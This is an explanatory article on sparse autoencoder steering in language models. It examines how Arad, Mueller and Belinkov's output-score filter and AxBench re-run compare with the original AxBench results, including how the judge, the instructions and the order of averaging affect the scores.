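# Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's 2025 defence of steering with sparse autoencoders

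## Sparse autoencoders, steering and the AxBench result

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break it into parts that people can name. These parts, called features, are directions in the model's internal space. Researchers also use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's internal activations so that its text moves towards a chosen concept. They do this by amplifying a feature while the model runs. SAEs steered poorly on AxBench, a benchmark published in January 2025. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that much of this poor performance came from the choice of features, and reported scores two to three times higher after discarding features that had little effect on the model's output.

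### From activations to labelled features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers. Each layer of the network uses that vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

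Single entries of the vector rarely mean much on their own. The hypothesis behind SAEs is that concepts correspond to directions, and that a model fits in many more directions than the vector has dimensions by letting them overlap a little. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes the vector *x* from the residual stream and produces a much longer vector *a*:

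$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ come from training, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero, so that most entries of *a* are zero for any given token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the few entries that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature, and the matching entry of *a*, its activation, measures how strongly the feature is present. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and *x* and penalises large activations. The match is never perfect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65%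 of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.

Features have no labels when training ends. To label them, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where each feature activates, and give a sample of those passages to a language model, which writes a short description. The open pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, collects activations over 10 million tokens and gives the describing model 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long. They put the cost at about 200 dollars per million features. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels for many open SAEs. These labels summarise what activates a feature, and can be written without examining how the feature affects the model's output.

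### Steering with a feature

The simplest way to steer with an SAE is to take the decoder column $d_i$ of the wanted feature, multiply it by some strength α, and add the result to the residual stream while the model is writing:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A variant, clamping, fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value and leaves the rest unchanged. In both cases, researchers usually express the strength as a steering factor, a multiplier on a reference activation that differs between papers. Templeton and colleagues used the highest activation they had recorded for the feature itself. Arad and colleagues use the activation $a_{\max}$ of whichever feature is strongest at that moment, and raise the target feature from $a_i$ to $a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}$, where *s* is the steering factor. A factor of 10 therefore represents different strengths in different papers.

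The best-known example of steering with a sparse autoencoder is Golden Gate Claude. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and clamped it to ten times its maximum activation. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic hosted an online version of the model with this feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

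The bridge feature's label matched its effect completely, but the same may not be true of other features. Templeton and colleagues picked the features in that part of their study, including the bridge, because they were easy to interpret, and said that the sample was not representative.

### AxBench

Testing whether this kind of steering works in general requires a benchmark, and until 2025 the existing ones covered a few methods on small tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

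Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma-2 models. They used 500 concepts in each of four settings (layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model). The concepts are varied and include "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "layout attributes in a UI design context". For every concept, they drew 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of ordinary user requests, and had the steered model answer each one at 14 steering factors, in up to 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to pick the best factor for that concept and the other five to calculate the reported score, so a factor that only happened to suit the first five would not raise the score.

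An LLM judge, gpt-4o-mini, gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: *c* for how well the text incorporates the concept, *i* for whether it is still on the topic of the instruction, and *f* for fluency. The steering score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

and it is zero if any of the ratings is zero. The judge needs all three because a model can otherwise do well by scattering words related to the concept through an incoherent answer.

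In one published example of the scoring, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With the SAE feature amplified, Gemma-2-9B wrote that natural selection had been "a resounding success" and praised the participants' enthusiasm. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. The answer produced by prompting stayed on topic and received 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

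These are the averages over the four settings for the methods that matter most to the later dispute:

| Method | How it steers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An LLM writes an instruction to bring in the concept, placed before the user's request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetuning that leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its hidden activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Finetuning through small extra matrices added to the model's weights | 0.615 |
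| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues' own method: one direction per concept, trained both to detect it and to steer towards it | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the decoder column of the feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | As SAE, but with the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 |

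The SAE averaged 0.165. An answer scores at least 1 if none of its ratings is zero, so at most about one answer in six mentioned the concept, stayed on topic and was readable, even minimally. ReFT-r1's average was more than three times as high. DiffMean, which requires little more than subtracting two averages, also had a higher average than the SAE, although concept by concept it beat the SAE only 58.7% of the time.

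Wu and colleagues were generous to SAEs in one respect, because their headline number comes from the better of two steering variants. The other variant, clamping, is the method behind Golden Gate Claude, and it averaged only 0.088. But SAEs were at a disadvantage in other respects. No SAEs existed for the instruction-tuned 2B model, so the benchmark used ones trained on the base model. The supervised methods also had a training set of 144 examples per concept, while the SAE feature was chosen by its Neuronpedia label.

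SAE-A was meant to remove that last handicap. For every feature, Wu and colleagues took its highest activation in each training example and used AUROC to measure how well that value separated texts with the concept from texts without it. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. They then steered with the feature that scored highest. On held-out texts, this selection raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

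This is probably the most informative comparison in the benchmark for understanding why SAEs did badly. If the problem had been that the labels pointed to features that had little to do with the concept, choosing features that do track it should have helped, but it didn't. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily steer the model towards it, and this is also true outside SAEs. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, detected concepts almost perfectly (0.940) but steered worse than the SAE features, at 0.098.

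Wu and colleagues caution that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single tokens and often miss more abstract patterns, and they regard the poor SAE scores as "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability". This caveat has some force, because the label is used both to select the feature and to judge the steered output. If the label is wrong, the feature may steer the model well towards something else and still score zero. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 avoid this risk because they learn from texts written to fit the label.

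SAE-A addresses only part of this worry. It corrects for labels that misstate what a feature detects, but not for features that detect what their labels describe and, when amplified, make the model write about something else or about nothing in particular.

### Earlier evidence that activation and effect differ

Anthropic had already described features of this sort in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which reports tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology. With steering factors between −5 and 5, the model's results on a general-knowledge test held up fairly well, but beyond that range they fell sharply. Even within the range, the effects often didn't match the features' labels. Turning up a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion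 views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature actually about immigration. The researchers concluded that there was "a disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior". Their measurements were noisy, with ten sampled answers per multiple-choice question, and 29 features out of millions is a small sample, but noise alone would not easily explain such a large gap between the abortion and immigration features.

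An example from Chalnev, Siu and Conmy's *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) suggests one reason for the mismatch. They found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on the names of months, but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. The feature fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and a year usually comes next. Another feature activates on "say" and promotes "hello". Language models are trained to predict the next token, so a feature that fires on one word may help predict the next word. Chalnev and colleagues call the month feature a cherry-picked example, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

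Paulo and colleagues introduced the term "output feature" for a feature that causes some property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. They found one in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. It tends to fire where a word about reputation is likely to come next, which is hard to recognise from the preceding text.

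Paulo and colleagues also compared two ways of describing the features in that layer. The first description was based on the texts that activate a feature, and they scored it by whether an LLM could use it to tell correctly marked activating tokens from wrongly marked ones. The second was based on the effect of amplifying the feature, and they scored it by how much less surprising an LLM found the description after reading steered text rather than ordinary text. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, which they take to mean that features that are hard to describe by their inputs are, on average, somewhat easier to describe by their effects. The correlation is weak and comes from one layer of one model, but it does not support the idea that a good input label predicts a clear effect.

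Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) provided more systematic evidence in the same month as AxBench. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, they tested labels for thousands of features in four language models. Some labels were based, as usual, on texts that activate the feature. Others were based on the tokens it promotes, which the researchers found either by projecting the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary or by amplifying the feature and seeing which tokens gained most. To test whether a label described the feature's effect, they generated one set of text with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, then asked an LLM judge which set fitted the label best. The usual labels were better at predicting what activates a feature, while those based on promoted tokens were better at predicting its effect on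 the text. The margins were often large, up to 15% to 30%.

Labels that described both what activates a feature and what amplifying it does generally did best on both tests, and one of their examples shows why. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it brings out the concept of war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

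Gur-Arieh and colleagues wanted better descriptions of features, and recommended output-based descriptions for steering. But describing a feature more accurately doesn't rule it out as a candidate for steering, even if it has hardly any effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov went on to measure each feature's effect, using what they call the output score, and dropped the features that scored low.

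## How the paper separates input features from output features

For each feature, Arad and colleagues list 20 tokens that its direction promotes and use the list to compute two scores. The input score is high when the tokens that activate the feature are also on the list. The output score is high when amplifying the feature makes a token on the list much more likely.

### The list of promoted tokens

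A language model makes a prediction by normalising its final vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the same operations to vectors from the middle of the network, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The technique became known as the logit lens.

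A feature's decoder column $d_i$ is a vector of the same length, so it can go through the same operations. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, did this for features in GPT-2 small, and Arad and colleagues do it for Gemma 2:

$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here LN is the normalisation. They keep the 20 tokens with the highest values. For one feature in layer 22, the first five are all forms of "hair". Capital letters and leading spaces produce separate tokens, so one word can take up several of the 20 places.

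Arad and colleagues treat this list as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role". But Bloom and Lin warned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits does not capture its whole effect, because later layers also process the feature.

### The input score

To compute the input score, Arad and colleagues take texts from Neuronpedia in which the feature activated strongly, at least 20 and at most 100 per feature, and note the token with the highest activation in each. If *T* is the collection of these tokens and *L* is the list of 20, the score is the share of *T* that also appears in *L*:

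$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

Repeated tokens seem to count each time they appear. Most of the published example scores are multiples of 1/45, so a score of 0.822 probably means that the strongest token was on the list in 37 of 45 texts.

Only exact matches count, so a feature that activates on "physician" and promotes "doctor" would score zero, just like a feature whose inputs are unrelated to the tokens it promotes.

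### The output score

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 listed tokens the model ranks highest as the next token. They then amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10 and look again. For each run they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where *p* is the probability of the best-placed listed token, *r* is its rank among all tokens and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference between the two runs:

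$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose that "hair" starts at rank 5,000 with a probability of 0.00001, and that amplifying the feature moves it to rank 1 with a probability of 0.81. Before steering, the rank weight is 0.98, so *P* is 0.98 × 0.00001, or practically zero. After steering, the rank weight is 1 − 1/256,000, so *P* is 0.809997. The output score is the difference between the two, 0.80999, which matches the rise in probability to five decimal places.

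The rank weight always has little effect. A token at rank *r* cannot have a probability above 1/*r*, because every token ranked above it is at least as likely. The weight therefore lowers *P* by at most 1/|*V*|, which is about 0.000004 for Gemma 2. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the low end of the range in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), the limit would be about 0.00003. Both limits are below 0.0001, the lowest threshold that Arad and colleagues use. In practice, the output score is the rise in probability of the most likely listed token.

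A score based on one token is higher for narrow features. If amplifying a feature spread all the probability evenly over the 20 listed tokens, the next word would certainly come from the list, but the score would be only about 0.05. This may be why, in the published examples, a feature whose first five tokens are all forms of "profile" scores 0.734, while one that promotes "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud" scores 0.451, although steering with either one produced readable text on its topic.

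The factor of 10 is also higher than the factors that worked best for these features (4 for "profile" and 1.6 for "crime"). Paulo and colleagues had warned that a strong enough intervention is trivial to interpret, because it can make the model produce the same output whatever the prompt. They recommended comparing features under equally strong interventions, with strength measured by how far each intervention shifts the model's predictions. Arad and colleagues instead hold the steering factor constant, but the same factor can shift the predictions much more for one feature than for another.

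Their two main examples show what the scores pick out:

| | "primary" feature | "hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering after "She saw a" | A sentence about a teacher | A sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| Strong steering | Repeats "school", with "primary" twice | Repeats "hair" |

Arad and colleagues describe the "primary" feature as failing to steer in any meaningful way. But at high strength, it makes the model write as if the previous word had been "primary", so the feature does have an effect, though on a different word from the ones at the top of its list. A low output score can therefore mean either that a feature does very little or that it promotes something the logit lens did not predict.

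Computing the output score takes 6 seconds per feature on average on one A40 graphics card. Scoring all the features in an SAE with 16,000 of them would take nearly 27 hours on one card, or under three and a half hours on the eight cards in the machine that Arad and colleagues used. Someone who already has candidate features for a concept needs to score only those, and scoring ten takes about a minute. The input score takes almost no computation once the activations are stored.

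### Where each kind of feature occurs

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2,600 and 4,200 features) to see how common input and output features are. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, input scores fell to nearly zero and output scores rose. Features in the middle layers scored low on both.

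This pattern fits the general picture of a model that processes its input in early layers and determines its output in later ones. But the high input scores in early layers may partly come from how the logit lens works. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into tokens at the end. A feature that detects the vector of the token "cleared" will therefore tend to have "cleared" at the top of its list. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *From Input to Output* that the projected tokens of an early-layer feature can simply restate what activated it.

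Arad and colleagues address the concern that the logit lens is hard to interpret in early layers. Many features there have coherent token lists, they argue, and input scores are high as early as layers 0 and 1. This is good evidence that the lists are readable, but a list that matches a feature's inputs may still be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on projected tokens were worse at predicting a feature's effect in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

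### Features that score high on both

Only a few features in the survey scored high on both measures. Arad and colleagues call these hybrid features and argue that they may be less suitable for steering. One in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. When they amplified it, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses", a word that is further down the list and often follows "contact". Another hybrid feature has "missions" at the top of its list and makes the model write "statement", as in "mission statement".

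Because the output score follows the best-placed token on the list, it gives the same credit for "lenses" as for "contact". To check whether hybrids generally behave like this, Arad and colleagues measured how strongly each generated token is associated with the top token on the feature's list. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two tokens occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

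$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

A positive PMI means the pair occurs more often than chance would predict. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce tokens with clearly higher PMI, whether their output scores were high or low. Features with high output scores and low input scores had negative PMI on average, probably because the generated token was often the top token itself, and words rarely follow themselves in ordinary text.

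The test supports the "contact lenses" explanation, although it covers only the 100 to 200 token pairs per model that had a stored PMI value. It does not directly measure how well hybrids steer. The paper's main filter does not use the input score, so it keeps hybrid features whose output scores are high enough.

Other researchers have compared the input and output sides of a feature by meaning instead of by exact token matches. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 features by hand and found similar input and output descriptions for 41%. Liu and colleagues had an LLM agent write the descriptions and found that the meanings differed for 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions on both sides. Both studies support the view that the two sides often differ, but also suggest that a sizeable minority of features activate on roughly what they promote.

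### The first steering experiment

Arad and colleagues then tested whether features with high output scores steer better. They had the model continue each of 50 openings, such as "She saw a" and "Once upon a time," for 20 tokens at 12 steering factors between 0.2 and 20. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens in a continuation that come from the feature's list of 20. The sentence about the girl with messy hair contains "hair" twice, so it would count as 2.

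The measure follows *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024), which tested steering on small models trained on simple stories. In a significant number of cases, single SAE features balanced steering and coherence better than ordinary steering vectors did.

A model that repeats "hair" 20 times would do extremely well on generation success alone, so Arad and colleagues added two safeguards. They discarded any steering factor with an average above 3, then chose the remaining one with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, and it is usually low for fluent writing.

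Without a filter, mean generation success was between 0.5 and 0.6, or about one listed token in every two continuations. The average rose steadily with the minimum output score, reaching 1.1 to 1.4 at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Much of the gain therefore came from dropping features that barely affected their listed tokens.

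Part of the improvement comes from the choice of layer. High output scores are concentrated in late layers, so the filter removes most early features. Among late layers alone (16 to 25 in the 2B model and 24 to 41 in the 9B model), the unfiltered average was already about 0.8. If we take the midpoints of the reported ranges, ignoring the earlier layers would achieve roughly a third of the full gain. The filter raised the late-layer average to between 1.1 and 1.4, so it also helps within those layers.

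### How much of the agreement is built in

The output score and generation success both depend on the same 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues select features that make one of these tokens more likely, then judge the selected features by how many of the tokens appear in the generated text. They also use generation success to help choose each feature's steering factor. The two measures are therefore bound to agree to some extent.

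A feature that made the model's writing sarcastic without using any of the feature's listed tokens would have an output score near zero and a generation success of zero. The experiment would count this as a correct prediction that the feature steers badly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) acknowledges a similar floor effect in its comparison of a logit lens measure with steering results, where concepts that score near zero on the logit lens measure trivially score near zero on steering.

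The random control does not address this problem. Arad and colleagues drew random sets of features of the same size as the filtered sets, averaged the results over 10 draws, and found no significant gain. The filtered features' advantage therefore doesn't come merely from using fewer features. But the output score and the outcome both depend on the token lists, while random selection does not, so the control cannot separate better steering from agreement caused by the shared lists.

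The output score comes from one predicted token, after one prompt, at a factor of 10. Generation success comes from 20 tokens after each of 50 prompts, usually at a different factor and with a penalty for incoherent text. On average, features that promoted their tokens after the scoring prompt, "In my experience," also did so in the generation test, which was not guaranteed. The scoring prompt is one of the 50, but that overlap is too small to explain the result. The output score is therefore a useful and fairly reliable way to predict whether a feature will make the model use particular words, and it takes little compute.

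Testing whether those words amount to the concept a user wanted requires a separate measure that does not use the list, such as the LLM judge in AxBench. Researchers can also change the selection method, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) does by using an alternative score.

### Concepts that a token list can miss

Some features promote a broad class of tokens, so a list of their top 20 would be misleading. Bloom and Lin found one in GPT-2 small that promotes tokens without a leading space, of which there are thousands. Another seemed to promote pairs of capital letters, judging by its top tokens, but its full set of logits showed that it promoted tokens in capitals generally.

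Abstract concepts raise the same difficulty. A feature for politeness might change the model's phrasing throughout an answer without making any single token much more likely after "In my experience,". Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that vocabulary-based methods may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that the usual selection methods, including the output score, do not generally distinguish abstract features from token-level ones. Researchers who select features by output score may therefore find ones for particular words when they are looking for something broader.

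Middle layers are difficult for a different reason, which is that the logit lens skips all the layers after a feature, and those layers may change its signal. Liu and colleagues argue that in middle layers neither the activating inputs nor the projected tokens reliably describe a feature's effect. *Query Lens*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes indirect effects through later parts of the model and finds coherent tokens for features that the ordinary logit lens leaves uninterpretable. The low scores that Arad and colleagues found in middle layers may therefore partly reflect a poor list of tokens. They suggest that these features play intermediate roles, which is compatible with this explanation.

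Arad and colleagues acknowledge three other limits. They studied only features from the residual stream, not from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers that write to it. This could matter because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the effects of MLP features considerably harder to predict than those of residual-stream features. They also tested only Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, so the layer pattern and the useful thresholds may differ elsewhere. The third limit is that they steered with one feature at a time. A concept that needs several features together could look impossible to steer if each feature scores low on its own.

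## The AxBench re-run and what the filter contributed

Arad and colleagues then tried the filter on AxBench. AxBench's LLM judge does not use the feature's list of promoted tokens, so a good result there is less circular than a good result on generation success.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov used only the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31, with AxBench's 500 concepts for each layer and the SAE feature paired with each concept. As in AxBench, they used five instructions per concept to choose among 14 steering factors (here from 0.4 to 100) and five others to calculate the score. They then removed every concept whose feature had an output score below a threshold and averaged the scores of the rest.

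| Method | Who ran it | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, at least 0.001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
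| DiffMean | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31 the average rises with every increase in the threshold. At layer 20 it falls from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold moves from 0.001 to 0.01. The features removed by that change, with output scores between 0.001 and 0.01, must therefore have averaged more than 0.373, while those between 0.01 and 0.1 averaged less than 0.338. Only the features scoring above 0.1 steer clearly better than the rest. The drop at layer 20 could be noise, but it is hard to tell because Arad and colleagues give no error bars for these scores and did not repeat the random control from their first experiment.

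The best scores at both layers come from the strictest of the four thresholds. With a threshold of 0.01, the scores would have been only 15% and 17% above the unfiltered ones.

### How much of the gain came from the filter

In the abstract, Arad and colleagues attribute "2–3x improvements" to filtering out features with low output scores. On AxBench, they get a nearly threefold improvement by comparing their filtered scores with the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues published. But their own unfiltered run had already scored well above those, with the same concepts and features. The total gain is therefore the product of two ratios, one for the change of set-up and one for the filter:

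| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Average of both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered re-run ÷ AxBench's SAE score | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Best filtered score ÷ unfiltered re-run | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Total: best filtered score ÷ AxBench's SAE score | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The filter accounts for 0.253 of the 0.355 points gained at layer 20 (71%) and 0.083 of the 0.330 points gained at layer 31 (25%). Across the two layers, about half of the total improvement was present before Arad and colleagues removed any features.

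At layer 31, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov also report that SAEs overtake ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 there and AxBench's SAE scored 0.140. The re-run SAE scored 0.387 without filtering, which closes about 95% of that gap. Filtering took the SAE past ReFT-r1, but the unfiltered SAE was only 0.014 behind.

The filter itself contributed a gain of 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Both are smaller than the roughly twofold gain in generation success, as one would expect if the shared token list had inflated that earlier result.

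### Why the unfiltered scores were higher

Arad and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their higher baseline. Wu and colleagues did not release the instructions they had sampled for each concept, so the re-run used different ones. Scores from an external LLM can also be unstable.

Random variation between samples of instructions probably explains little of this. Each average covers 500 concepts, so chance differences should mostly cancel out, yet the layer 31 score nearly tripled. A systematic difference is a more plausible explanation, and there are several.

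Arad and colleagues replaced the original AxBench judge, gpt-4o-mini, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. A judge that is slightly more willing to recognise a concept can raise the scores a lot, because AxBench gives an overall score of 0 to any answer with a concept rating of 0. Some evidence suggests that the original judge was too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found several answers that matched the concept's label, or came close to it, and still received 0 from an OpenAI judge.

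Arad and colleagues also matched the instructions to the type of concept, instead of using Alpaca-Eval throughout. They used general requests from a collection called Dolly for text concepts, school maths problems from GSM8K for mathematical concepts, and Alpaca-Eval for code. An unsteered answer to a maths problem may well contain a mathematical concept while staying on topic. This would raise both the concept rating and the instruction rating, though only for some of the concepts.

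Other changes could have lowered the scores. Wu and colleagues only add the feature's direction to the original vector. In Arad and colleagues' formula, the model instead continues from the SAE's reconstruction of that vector, with the target feature amplified, so whatever the SAE fails to capture is lost. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this loss by calculating the reconstruction error before the edit and adding it back afterwards. If the re-run's code follows the published formula, the model worked with slightly damaged activations, which would be more likely to hurt fluency than to help it.

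The choice of steering factor also affects the comparison between filtered and unfiltered features. AxBench picks the factor with the best judge score, while Arad and colleagues use the ratio of generation success to perplexity from their first experiment. Their rule doesn't use the judge's scores, so it should generally find worse factors. The reported judging cost of 65 dollars is consistent with the judge having no role in choosing factors. It comes to about 0.4 cents per rating if the judge rated only the five test answers for each of the 1,000 concepts, but about 0.03 cents if it also rated five answers per concept at all 14 factors.

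For features with low output scores, the rule's choice of factor can be arbitrary. If a feature never makes the model write any of its 20 listed tokens, its generation success is zero at every factor and all the ratios are equal. In the published examples from Arad and colleagues' first experiment, three features with an output score of 0 (for "engineers", "machines" and "exposure") all have an "optimal" factor of 0.2, the weakest setting they tried. Features with high output scores have factors between 1.6 and 6. If the same thing happened in the AxBench run, many low-scoring features were barely amplified in the answers the judge saw. Some of them might have expressed their concept at a higher factor, which AxBench's own rule could have found. The gap between filtered and unfiltered features may therefore be wider in the re-run than under the original procedure.

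Jørgensen and Hansen's reproduction, which stayed closer to AxBench, did not show the same jump. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, using 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels. They used Alpaca-Eval instructions and an OpenAI judge, and describe their results as largely consistent with AxBench's. Their layers and steering method differ a little from both other studies, so the comparison is not fully controlled, but their result makes it more likely that something in the re-run's set-up raised the baseline.

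### The order of averaging

The two studies also average the ratings in a different order, which may matter more than any of the differences above. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then the ordinary mean of those scores. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five test answers, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages.

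Suppose that a feature produces these five answers:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |

The first answer is about the concept and ignores the instruction. The other four follow the instruction and ignore the concept. No answer does both, so AxBench's procedure gives the feature 0. With the procedure that Arad and colleagues describe, the score is

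$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.4} + \frac{1}{1.6} + \frac{1}{2}} = 0.83$$

This is higher than LoRA's average at either layer, for a feature that never once did what the user wanted.

The example is extreme, but averaging the ratings first also raises the score in ordinary cases. Suppose a feature brings in the concept awkwardly in one answer out of five, so that the concept rating is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, while every instruction and fluency rating is 2. Scoring each answer separately gives 1.5 once and 0 four times, for an average of 0.3. Averaging the ratings first gives a concept rating of 0.2 and a score of 0.5, which is 1.7 times as high. If the one mention gets a 2 instead, the two scores are 0.4 and 0.86.

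Averaging the ratings before taking the harmonic mean never gives a lower score than taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging. This is because the harmonic mean is concave, so its value at the average of several points is at least as high as the average of its values at those points. The two procedures agree when all five answers have the same ratings, and differ most when a feature works only occasionally.

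The re-run's unfiltered scores were 1.5 times as high as AxBench's at layer 20 and 2.8 times as high at layer 31. A difference in how the scores were averaged could explain all of the gap at layer 20 and much of it at layer 31. This is a calculation from the stated formulas and does not prove that the averaging was the cause. Anyone with the individual ratings could find out by calculating the scores both ways.

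The order of averaging may cause the figures above to understate the filter's share of the improvement. Features that express their concept only occasionally gain the most from averaging first, and the filter probably removes many of them. If each answer were scored separately, the unfiltered average might fall further than the filtered one.

The change in set-up does affect the comparison with other methods, whose scores are taken directly from AxBench, with its judge, instructions and order of averaging. ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher in the new set-up. If it had gained as many points at layer 31 as the unfiltered SAE did, it would have reached 0.648, well above the filtered SAE's 0.470. There is no reason to expect exactly that gain, but a similar one is consistent with the published figures.

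### The concepts that drop out

When the filter rejects a concept's feature, Arad and colleagues leave that concept out of the average rather than look for a better feature. The other methods have to steer towards all 500 concepts.

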